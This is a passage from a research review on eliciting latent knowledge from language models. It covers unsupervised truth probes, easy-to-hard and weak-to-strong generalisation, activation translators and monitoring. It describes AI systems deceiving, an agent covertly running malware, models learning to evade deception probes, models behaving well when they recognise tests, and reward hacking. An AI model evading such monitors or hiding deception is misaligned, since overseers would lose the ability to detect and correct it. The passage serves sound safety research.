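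The unsupervised methods included CCS, the first principal component, and bootstrapped prompting, which uses a model's earlier predictions as examples for later ones. The easy-to-hard method was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

### Distractions more prominent than the truth

The first dataset paired a correct solution with an incorrect one for each school maths problem from GSM8K, and the task was to pick the correct one. Canavan and colleagues then added a feature that favoured one of the two solutions at random, regardless of which was correct.

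| Added feature | What changed | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The prompt said that a professor had given the same answer as one solution | A fall of more than 10 percentage points |
| Punctuation | One solution had extra full stops, exclamation marks and question marks | Within 5 points of the original |
| Tense | One solution was in the past or future tense | Within 2 points of the original |

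Their explanation is that agreement with a professor is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. The 2023 experiments with "Banana" and Alice's opinion had already shown that CCS can pick up a distracting feature, and these results show that prompting and easy-to-hard probes can too. Giving weight to a professor's answer can be reasonable, since professors are usually right about school maths. In this dataset the professor was right only half the time, which a method cannot learn without labels.

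The next two datasets contain distractions that occur naturally. LIAR contains political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, with no correlation between the two. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the correctness labels, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles that combined many principal components still matched the leaning labels better.

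The pattern was similar on Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

These results weaken the hope that a task description can replace labels. The prompts named the intended concept in plain English, but most methods returned a different one. Another possible cause of the LIAR result is that an eight-billion-parameter model that can't look anything up doesn't know whether many political claims are true, which would leave little for any method to elicit. But the success of the ensembles suggests that the activations held at least some of this information.

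### Training data with few or no bad examples

CCS and the principal-component method should fail on training sets that contain only correct or only wrong solutions, because every example then has the same answer and centring removes the truth signal.

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. As expected, both kinds of probe did significantly worse when trained on only correct solutions than on balanced data. But they did about as well or better when trained on only wrong solutions.

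It is unclear why the two extremes differ. The model may represent wrong solutions as varying more in how wrong they are. For example, on a truth scale from −1 to +1, it might place some wrong solutions at −1 and others, with subtler mistakes, at −0.2. Centring removes the average but not this spread, so a probe could still find the truth direction. Correct solutions might all sit close to +1, leaving little spread to find. The favourable case, where most solutions are wrong, is less useful in practice because people looking for rare failures usually have data that is mostly fine.

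A more realistic test used sequences of ten commands for a computer's command line. In the safe sequences, an AI agent tried to complete an assigned task. In the malicious ones, the agent pretended to do so but downloaded a dummy malware file and ran it on the tenth step. The data came from an earlier study of how to monitor such agents. After filtering, it contained 3,438 sequences from 157 tasks, and no task appeared in both the training and test sets.

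When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them had an AUROC above 0.75 on either model. The easy-to-hard probe was trained on other data, so the balance of these sequences could not affect it. It reached 0.87 on the 70B model but only 0.67 on the 8B model, where CCS could reach 0.75 with balanced training data.

These scores would be hard to use in practice. If 10 of 1,000 sequences are malicious, an AUROC of 0.75 means that, on average, about 250 safe sequences look more suspicious than a given malicious one. At 0.87, about 130 still do.

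The command data had problems besides imbalance. In a shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues report that unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced training sets, because features such as answer length were more salient than malice. The scores may even be too high, because a probe could gain some accuracy by recognising the writer. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones.

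### Questions with no right answer

To test whether methods' scores reflect uncertainty where they should, Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with political opinions, such as a claim about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would score correct solutions very high, wrong ones very low, and opinions in between.

They measured this with relative confidence, the share of the total variation in scores that comes from variation among the maths solutions:

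relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G stands for the maths scores, P for the political scores, and μ for an average. The examples below are invented. In each, half the maths solutions score +1 and half score −1.

| Political scores | Relative confidence | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 100% | Confident only about maths |
| Half +0.5, half −0.5 | 80% | Less confident about politics |
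| Half +1, half −1 | 50% | Equally confident about both |
| Half +5, half +3 | 10% | The scores mainly separate politics from maths |

Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60%. CCS mostly separated the maths from the politics. Bootstrapped prompting judged the maths well but treated the opinions like factual claims and marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

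The second failure, confidently labelling one side's opinions "true", is more worrying because the results look normal and people who share those opinions may not see a problem. A probe that sorts maths from politics is easy to notice, and the mixture of the two is artificial. Canavan and colleagues got good results from a probe trained with labels by giving opinions a target of 0.5, but someone first had to decide which claims were opinions.

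### Easy-to-hard generalisation

The main alternative to unsupervised methods is to use only labels that people can get right. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested models on hard questions with no examples, with easy labelled examples and with hard labelled examples. They measured how much of the improvement from hard examples the models also got from easy ones.

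On four question-answering datasets, labelled easy questions usually gave Llama-2-70b 70% to 100% of the accuracy gain on hard questions that labelled hard questions gave, often with as few as ten examples in the prompt. Easy questions can work better than hard ones when the hard ones are mislabelled more often. A probe trained on high-school science questions with 10% of the labels wrong did better on college-level tests than one trained on college questions with 20% wrong.

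Hase and colleagues think that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by getting it to answer according to an internal representation of truth that works at any difficulty. Unsupervised methods depend on much the same assumption. Some of the gain could come from learning the task's format, which explains much of the improvement from randomly labelled examples in other experiments. To check this, Hase and colleagues tried trivially simple examples in the right format, and found that the difficulty of the examples still affected the results.

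The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. The model recovered 74% of the gap on college questions when the examples were eighth-grade science questions, and 57% when they were third-grade questions. Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to problems that nobody can label reliably, such as unsolved scientific questions.

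Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, are more pessimistic. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question, using a standard formula from educational testing:

P(model j answers question i correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θⱼ − βᵢ))

where θⱼ is the model's ability and βᵢ is the question's difficulty. They sorted each of six benchmarks into ten levels, fine-tuned models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. With larger gaps the gains faded, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the untrained model. Human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little correlation with difficulty for the models, so Hase and colleagues' "hard" questions may have included many that were easy for a model.

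The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned models already trained to follow instructions, and reported the change from each model's starting accuracy. If such a model already performs close to its ability, fine-tuning can elicit little more, so a small gain doesn't mean that easy labels are worse than hard ones. Both studies found that generalisation weakens as the gap in difficulty between training and test data widens, and wide gaps are the important case for superhuman models.

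Canavan and colleagues tested the method differently, using two tasks that have almost nothing in common, comparing numbers and spotting malware. An AUROC of 0.87 is impressive given that difference. The drop to 0.67 on the smaller model fits Bao and colleagues' finding that truth directions are more consistent in more capable models, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

The probe trained on correct labels for easy examples also tracked political leaning more than factual correctness on LIAR, although those examples contained no politics. Such labels rule out only features that disagree with the truth on the training examples.

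*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an extreme example, using models that answer an "ally" truthfully and deceive a "rival". With an ally, the true answer is always the answer the model is supposed to give, so a truth probe trained only on ally cases gets the same labels as a probe for the prescribed answer. On rival cases, that probe's AUROC for truth was 0.006, so it almost always ranked false answers above true ones. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000, which shows that the activations did contain the truth. The first probe failed because its training labels could not distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer. The size of the effect depended on how the model was trained, as two other runs that differed from each other only in step size and batch size scored 0.056 and 0.815.

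Easy questions present the same difficulty whenever "true" and "what people believe" coincide on them, as with the direct translator and the human simulator.

### Ensembles and hybrid methods

Canavan and colleagues tested two possible remedies. The first combines many unsupervised probes, in the hope that at least one tracks the truth. The second uses unsupervised methods to find the salient concepts in the hard data, and easy labels to exclude the wrong ones. The theorem by Qiu and colleagues, which also combines coherence with some labelled examples, gives the second remedy some support.

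The simplest hybrid trained one probe on a weighted sum of the CCS loss on the hard examples and an ordinary supervised loss on the number comparisons. The ensembles combined the scores of up to 256 random probes or principal components, with weights from one of two rules:

- **Consensus.** Add the probes one at a time. If a probe agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training examples, add it as it is, and otherwise reverse it first.
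- **Easy labels.** Measure each probe's AUROC on the number comparisons, subtract 0.5, divide by 0.1, and make the weight proportional to the exponential of the result.

Under the second rule, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the easy task gets e⁴ (about 55) times the weight of one that performs at chance. But in an ensemble of one such probe and 127 at chance, the good probe has only 30% of the total weight. The consensus rule prevents the probes from cancelling each other out, but if most of them partly track political leaning, their consensus will track it too.

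The remedies helped in some cases. Ensembles of principal components avoided the political distraction on LIAR but not the toxicity distraction on Civil Comments. On the mixture of maths and politics, a principal-component ensemble weighted with easy labels did not judge even the maths well. Rescaling the probes so that each contributed equal variation worsened results on the maths problems that included a professor's opinion. Cluster normalisation, which had helped CCS when prompts included Alice's opinion, made no noticeable difference on those problems.

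### Failures that nobody would notice

Canavan and colleagues could tell that most methods had found political leaning instead of correctness because LIAR has labels for both. Someone with only the statements would have received confident answers that appeared to answer the question in the prompt. Trying several methods would not have helped much, since nearly all of them picked up political leaning and would therefore tend to agree. Checking for a low CCS loss would not have helped either, because the wrong feature can also produce one.

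Canavan and colleagues call this a silent failure. Their example is a system that uses unsupervised elicitation to detect AIs breaking the law in ways people would not notice. Nobody could test the detector on real cases, so people might not learn it was inadequate until it failed catastrophically. Researchers can check whether a method's answers correlate with a distraction, but only if they have thought of that distraction and can measure it.

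Easy-to-hard generalisation has the same problem. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if people can't judge performance on a hard task, they can't directly measure how well training on an easy task carries over to it. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistaken conclusions, but in AI alignment a mistake may come to light only after a developer has deployed a dangerous system. Bowkis and colleagues suggest developing either a theory of generalisation good enough to predict the outcome or better ways for people to judge hard tasks.

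In the meantime, researchers can practise on substitutes. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and research problems whose solutions appeared after a model's training cutoff. Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on data with the difficulties that real applications would have. They add that success on their own datasets would not guarantee success elsewhere, because real tasks may have unforeseen difficulties.

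### Gaps in the tests and later work

The study did not cover fine-tuning, which produced many of the best results for self-generated labels, or weak-to-strong methods, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one's labels. It also left out models that deliberately interfere with elicitation, and consistency rules more sophisticated than those of CCS and bootstrapping. Canavan and colleagues suggest that researchers could rebalance a training set using rough predictions from simple prompting, though a salient distraction might corrupt those predictions too. The models they tested were far less capable than today's best, which may represent truth more clearly.

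*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes a detector that learns what safe examples look like and flags anything unusual, so it needs no unsafe examples for training. This could catch new kinds of attack, but it can also raise false alarms on harmless inputs that differ from the training data. Operators may respond by loosening the threshold, which lets more real attacks through. The detector also depends on someone having judged the training examples to be safe. The paper recommends such detectors as a complement to supervised ones.

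Weak-to-strong methods have improved quickly on a benchmark. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better methods and scored each one by how much of the gap it closed between the weak teacher and the strong model's full ability. According to Anthropic's *automated alignment researchers*, two people closed 23% of the gap in seven days, and the agents then reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. But the agents could check their progress on an evaluation server, which is impossible when nobody has the right answers. The Decoder's *claude beat human researchers on an alignment task and then the results* reports that the gains vanished on a production model.

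*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on examples whose oversight ranges from poor to good, and telling it how good the oversight of each example is. In use, operators would ask the model to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. The model would have to extrapolate from the evaluators it had seen to one better than any of them, which is another form of easy-to-hard generalisation.

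## What a complete alignment pipeline would need

Most unsupervised methods do a single job, such as finding a direction, labelling data or steering a model. Developers who wanted to make a superhuman model honest would have to combine several of them, and a weakness in one part could spoil the rest. For the system that guards the diamond, they would need:

1. a model that represents whether the diamond is really there, not just what the camera will show;
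2. a way to list the features that might be this one;
3. a way to choose among them;
4. a way to turn the choice into behaviour, by steering the model or training it with a reward model;
5. a check that doesn't rely on the same signal as the earlier steps;
6. monitoring while the model is in use.

### A model that represents the concept

No method can elicit a concept the model lacks, which is why ICM failed on the poems about the sun. For facts that people can check, models mostly do have a concept of truth, since labelled probes can separate true statements from false ones in many of them. For facts beyond human knowledge, the only support for this is Burns's argument that representing truth would help a model predict text.

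A probe may find little in a model that works out its answers in writing, but it might find more in one that solves problems without writing out its reasoning, because such a model has to do more of the work in its activations. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

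Current methods lack a test of whether a model represents the truth of a statement that nobody can check. If a search finds no such representation, the model may not have one, or the search may have missed it.

### Listing the candidate features

Searches for candidate features often return too many. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) notes that even a short transcript can give thousands to millions of sparse-autoencoder activations to interpret, many of them about syntax or word choice. If 50 features are active at each token, a 1,000-token reply produces 50,000 activations. The researchers therefore averaged the residual stream over each conversation turn and trained the autoencoder on the averages, which would reduce the 50,000 activations to 50.

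In one transcript, an assistant wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The ordinary features that responded most strongly were about digits and arithmetic, while the top averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. Averaged features were worse at identifying a turn among ten (74%, compared with 95% for ordinary features), but a judge model preferred them as a complete description 77% of the time.

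In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) avoid training anything. Each neuron in a model's feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, so the model already contains a list of directions. They chose neurons using the texts that most activated each one, automated descriptions of the neurons, and estimates of each neuron's effect on the output. The chosen neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labels, but they steered models about as well as trained methods.

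None of these lists comes with any assurance that the model's own belief is on it.

### Translating activations into text

Another approach is to have a language model describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Anthropic's shorter account, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that the researchers can't check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes. They instead count a description as good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it.

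Training works as follows:

1. Cut a text at a random point and record the activation h at the last token. Have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarise the text up to that point.
2. Train the verbaliser to write the summary from h, and the reconstructor to produce h from the summary.
3. Take new activations without summaries, and have the verbaliser write descriptions of them.
4. Have the reconstructor produce an estimate ĥ from each description, and reward the verbaliser with −‖h − ĥ‖².
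5. Train the reconstructor to bring its estimates closer to the real activations, and repeat from step 3.

The first two steps are necessary because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. They also teach it to write readable summaries, and a penalty for drifting from that style helps keep the text readable. Nothing else in the objective requires the descriptions to make sense to people.

The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

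share explained = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E is an average over activations and h̄ is the average activation. The share was about 0.3–0.4 after the summaries and 0.6–0.8 after full training.

The method is unsupervised in that it needs no labels for what an activation means and no person judges individual descriptions. But it depends on summaries from a model that has already had a great deal of human input.

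Some evidence suggests that the descriptions reflect what the model computes. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet about a carrot, the descriptions indicated that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, though steering worked only about half the time. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English prompt in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it took the user for a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies.

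The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, one might name a king the text never mentions. Such errors can survive training because the reward depends on reconstruction, and the wrong king from the right dynasty may still help the reconstructor. Claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

Omissions may matter more for eliciting knowledge. Suppose truth accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations. A translator that explains 80% of the variance could leave truth out, and including it would raise that figure by at most one percentage point. Training therefore gives little incentive to report a feature that explains little variance, however important it is to people.

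In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2026) train a translator with labels instead. For example, they tell a model to imagine that it is a pirate, then ask it the colour of the sky. A second language model writes questions and answers about how the first will behave, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". A decoder learns to answer these questions from the first model's activations. It often gets only the activations for the question about the sky, so that it can't read the instruction directly. The dataset has 16,732 items, and its labels are reliable because the researchers know the instruction.

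When a model was told to pretend to be a particular scientist, this decoder identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4 did from reading the conversation. The decoder can also answer a specific question, such as whether a model is biased, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes whatever helps reconstruct the activations. But as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, supervised translators can train only on cases where researchers already know what the activations encode. Nobody knows what activations encode when they represent superhuman knowledge.

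### Burns's scheme for choosing among truth-like features

In 2022, Burns sketched a way to choose the model's own belief from a list of candidates. It depends on four hypotheses:

1. The model consistently represents only a few truth-like features. It may often be useful to represent whether an answer is true and whether people would think so, but rarely what Bill Gates in particular would think.
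2. A method like CCS can find these features one after another. After finding the first, it searches for another that also has a low loss but doesn't correlate with the first, and so on.
3. One of the features is what the model itself believes.
4. Unsupervised tests can provide the little information needed to tell which one.

Choosing one of N candidates takes log₂N bits of information. Burns expected to have two to eight candidates, which would take one to three bits, and thought that even 1,024 candidates, which would take ten bits, would probably not be very different.

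The simplest case has two candidate features, "what a human would say" and "what the model believes", so one bit is enough to choose between them. Burns's test uses questions that only a superhuman model can answer. Because people don't know the answers, the first feature should give probabilities near 50%, while the second should give probabilities near 0% or 100%. The probabilities of "Yes" below are invented.

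| Question | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Is 22+59=237? | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| First superhuman question | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Second superhuman question | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| Third superhuman question | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The easy questions determine the orientation of both features but can't distinguish them. On the superhuman questions, A is on average 0.01 away from 0.5 and B is 0.46 away, so B should be the model's belief, and nobody needs to know the answers to work this out. CCS might even choose B by itself if it trained only on superhuman questions, because a probe that outputs 0.5 for both members of a pair has a loss of 0.25, while B's loss would be close to zero.

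The test fails if people are confident but wrong. One reader of Burns's proposal expected this to happen whenever people think they have all the relevant information. Suppose the camera shows the diamond on its pedestal, but the model has detected weak signs of tampering. The "what a human would say" feature might give a 98% probability that the diamond is there, while the model's own estimate might be 30%. The test picks the human feature because it is further from 0.5. The scheme can therefore fail on the example that motivated the search for latent knowledge. Other confident features, such as the views of a political movement, could also pass the test.

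Searching for uncorrelated features may also be a mistake. Suppose the model's belief and "what a human would say" are yes-or-no features that agree on 90% of questions, and each is "yes" half the time. Their correlation is then 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. A search that rejects anything correlated with "what a human would say" would reject the model's belief too, unless it used only questions on which the two disagree.

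Another reader thought there could be far more candidates than Burns expected. In the reader's example, a model gives each unrelated fact its own axis and puts a statement at +1 and its denial at −1. Any direction whose coordinates are all +1 or −1 then gives every statement and its denial opposite scores. There are eight such directions for three facts and 2¹⁰⁰ for 100 facts, so identifying one of them would take 100 bits. The reader didn't think real models store facts this way, but expected them to combine groups of facts, such as those that Democrats believe and Republicans don't, with a similar result. Nobody has counted the truth-like features in a large model, so the first hypothesis remains a guess.

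### A simulated misaligned speaker

Burns also considered a model that represents what a misaligned AI system would say. Such a system might be as knowledgeable as the model itself, so confidence on superhuman questions can't give it away. Suppose developers have found both this feature and the model's own belief but don't know which is which. They could proceed as follows:

1. Find the questions on which the two features disagree. These are exactly the questions on which the misaligned speaker would lie.
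2. Train one classifier to predict the disagreements from the representations behind the first feature, and another to do so from those behind the second.
3. Conclude that the feature whose representations make the disagreements easier to predict belongs to the liar.

The last step assumes that lying is deliberate. A simulated liar would have to keep track of when it was lying in order to decide when to lie, whereas an honest speaker would not. If the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.70, the one with 0.95 would point to the liar.

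This assumption is easier to doubt than the one about human uncertainty. A speaker can mislead people by repeating a fixed set of claims without comparing them with the truth. An honest speaker might also represent when others would lie, because this helps to predict what those others say. Since both features are part of the same model's activations, it isn't clear how to separate the representations behind them. Burns also assumed that the simulated speaker would not be aware of the test, and offered the idea only as a rough sketch, without experiments.

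### What a small amount of trusted supervision could add

Labels could also provide the missing bits. A single reliable label on a question where two candidates disagree is enough to choose between them. But the label can't come from human opinion, because people would favour the candidate "what a human would say". Possible sources include calculations with checkable results and, if the model can predict the news, forecasts of next month's events, which developers can check once the month has passed. Developers would still have to assume that the choice carries over to questions that never get an answer.

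Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a large number of unreliable labels instead. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model standing in for human supervisors. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. They then measured

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

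where "ceiling" is the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 81%, the student has recovered 70% of the gap.

With a GPT-2-level model as the teacher and GPT-4 as the student, ordinary fine-tuning recovered about half the gap on language tasks. Adding a loss term that encouraged the student to keep its own confident answers when the teacher disagreed raised this to nearly 80%. Like the confidence term in CCS, this term rewards decisive answers without specifying which answer is right. Results were much worse for reward models, which developers would need to train an assistant.

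Burns, Izmailov and colleagues acknowledged that a strong model may imitate human errors more easily than a small model's errors, because human errors are so common in the strong model's training data. In that case, the strong model would learn to simulate its human supervisors, errors included. AI agents have since found weak-to-strong training methods that do better on a benchmark, but the gains vanished on a production model. Weak-to-strong training is therefore a plausible way to get more out of imperfect labels, but developers can't yet rely on it to produce a model that outperforms its supervisors.

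### Turning the choice into behaviour

Developers can change a model's behaviour by steering it or training it. Steering is easy to reverse, but its effects vary across inputs and it often has side effects. Training is more established, and reward models built from ICM's labels have already been used to train working Claude assistants. However, those labels came from a model's predictions, not from an internal feature identified as its belief.

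To use an internal feature in training, developers could subtract a penalty from the ordinary reward:

total reward = task reward − λ·D(h)

where D(h) is a probe's estimate that the activation h reflects deception, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The trouble is that the model may learn to lower D without becoming honest.

This can happen without the model intending it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, and 100 of them are deceptive and earn a high task reward. The probe catches 95 of those, so training penalises the 95 and reinforces the other five. If those five share a style or an internal pattern that the probe misses, deceptive answers of that kind become more common. Eventually the probe may detect almost no deception, and its readings alone can't show whether deception has stopped or changed form.

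A linear probe may be especially easy to evade. If D = σ(θ·h + b) and θ·h + b = 3, the probe gives a 95% probability of deception. If θ has length 1, moving h by 6 in the direction opposite to θ lowers the probability to 5%. This changes the activation along only one of thousands of dimensions, and the others can still carry information about deception, just as many perpendicular CCS directions could separate true from false.

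Current evidence suggests that models trained against a deception detector can learn to evade it, but that this may be manageable. In experiments published in February 2026, researchers trained models against deception detectors in a realistic coding environment. Some models changed their internal representations so that the detector no longer worked. Others kept producing deceptive text but added justifications that got past it. A sufficiently strong penalty for drifting from the original model, combined with the detector penalty, could suppress both. The drift penalty discourages elaborate changes, so honesty may become the easier way to satisfy the detector. However, it also restricts what the model can learn from the rest of its training. To tune it, developers need to know which outputs are deceptive, and they would not know this on tasks beyond their understanding.

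In a parallel case, Shone and Dunlap examined public models whose developers had trained them to forget hazardous cybersecurity facts. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Good scores after training are weak evidence if the training directly targeted them.

### Checks that use a different signal

A second probe on the same activations is a poor check on the first, because both may respond to the same feature and miss the same deceptive answers. If two checks each miss 10% of deceptive answers and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both, but if they respond to the same feature, as many as 10% may. Developers also need to keep the second check out of training, or the model may learn to evade it too.

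Chen, Wen and Kirchner show in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* how this can work when a failure is measurable. AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, in models with two to seven billion parameters. For each problem, the agents optimised scores on three to five benchmarks. The researchers then checked the results on another benchmark that the agents never saw, and afterwards in automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The best methods improved scores on the unseen benchmarks for all ten problems. Results from optimising only one benchmark did not generalise. Chen and colleagues contrast these problems with eliciting latent knowledge, which has no such benchmark.

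Behavioural checks are less useful if models recognise them. If a model misbehaved in 5% of real cases, but recognised 90% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, testers would see misbehaviour only 0.5% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions suggesting that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested when it hadn't said so. These descriptions appeared more often on test transcripts than on real traffic, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. This pattern supports the measurement, although nobody can directly check what the model believed.

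Steering offers a partial remedy. Lindsey's team used it to suppress Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses this work as its motivating example. Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple activation steering worked better there than complex methods. But if the steering vector also changes the model's caution or willingness to comply, the steered model may not behave as the ordinary model would when it doesn't suspect a test.

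A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring it for signs that the model intends to misbehave, but warns that this misses some cases and may not remain possible. Lindsey's report suggests that this check is getting weaker. Besides the finding about Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As this check weakens, developers have to rely more on activations and have less evidence to compare them with.

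*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training a model to fill part of this gap. The model would learn from a large collection of experiments on another model, then practise on oversight tasks with verifiable answers. It would then answer questions such as whether the other model has a hidden objective, and produce data to support its answers. The success of this research plan would depend on whether skills from the verifiable tasks carry over to questions nobody can verify.

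### Monitoring in use

Activation monitors are the part of the pipeline closest to practical use. Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text are forming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Lindsey's team has also shifted its priorities from fully explaining neural networks towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months.

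Simpler probes may catch specific problems. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) looked for cases where a model gets a good score by cheating, for example by copying a memorised solution when told to solve the problem itself. On three benchmarks, three leading open models did this in 50–96% of their attempts. Goodfire averaged activations over each of two sets of simple synthetic code examples and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction. Probes built on this direction caught cases that language models reading the written reasoning missed. The internet texts that most activated the direction included one about computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast, which is evidence that the direction tracks gaming a measure in general, not just a quirk of the code examples. The method still required someone to name the behaviour and supply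 the examples.

Even rare false alarms add up at scale. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation of 481 million transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them would produce 481,000 false alarms.

For problems nobody has named, developers could use anomaly detection, which learns what activations normally look like and flags departures. The inputs can be scores along learned directions, such as one truth probe at each layer, as in the detector that Mallen and colleagues built for their quirky models. If s is the list of scores for a new input, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the scores on trusted inputs, a standard measure of how unusual s is would be

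d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Suppose probes at two layers normally agree, with a correlation of 0.9, and their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores of 2 and 2 give d² = 4.2, while scores of 2 and −2 give d² = 80, because the probes rarely disagree this much even though each score is unremarkable by itself. In the vault, such a disagreement might mean that the model was processing the question differently because of tampering, or only that the question was in an unusual style.

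The reader who expected an enormous number of truth-like features suggested a detector that doesn't have to choose among them. For each new plan, it would search for a consistent way of judging statements that rates obviously good plans as good but this one as bad, and flag the plan if it finds one. If the model's own belief is among the ways of judging it can find, the detector should catch every plan the model believes is bad. It would also flag harmless plans that look bad only to people or from some other coherent point of view. But the theorems about CCS show that without limits on the ways of judging, the search can find one that rates almost anything as bad. The detector therefore still needs a way to exclude arbitrary features without excluding the truth.

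### Why truth is not enough

Burns thought that making models robustly honest would solve much of the alignment problem. The vault's owner could learn from a truthful model that the diamond is gone, or that a plan to protect it would endanger a guard. But the model's truthfulness would not settle how much danger to accept to protect the diamond.

Consistency helps less with values than with facts. Rules such as "A is better than B, so B is not better than A" leave six equally consistent rankings of three outcomes and more than 3.6 million of ten. A model's training text makes some rankings more likely than others, and ICM can recover a group's usual opinions from it, but groups disagree and a common opinion may be wrong. Someone has to decide whose values the model should follow and what it should do when those values conflict, whether in a constitution, in laws or in instructions from its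 users.
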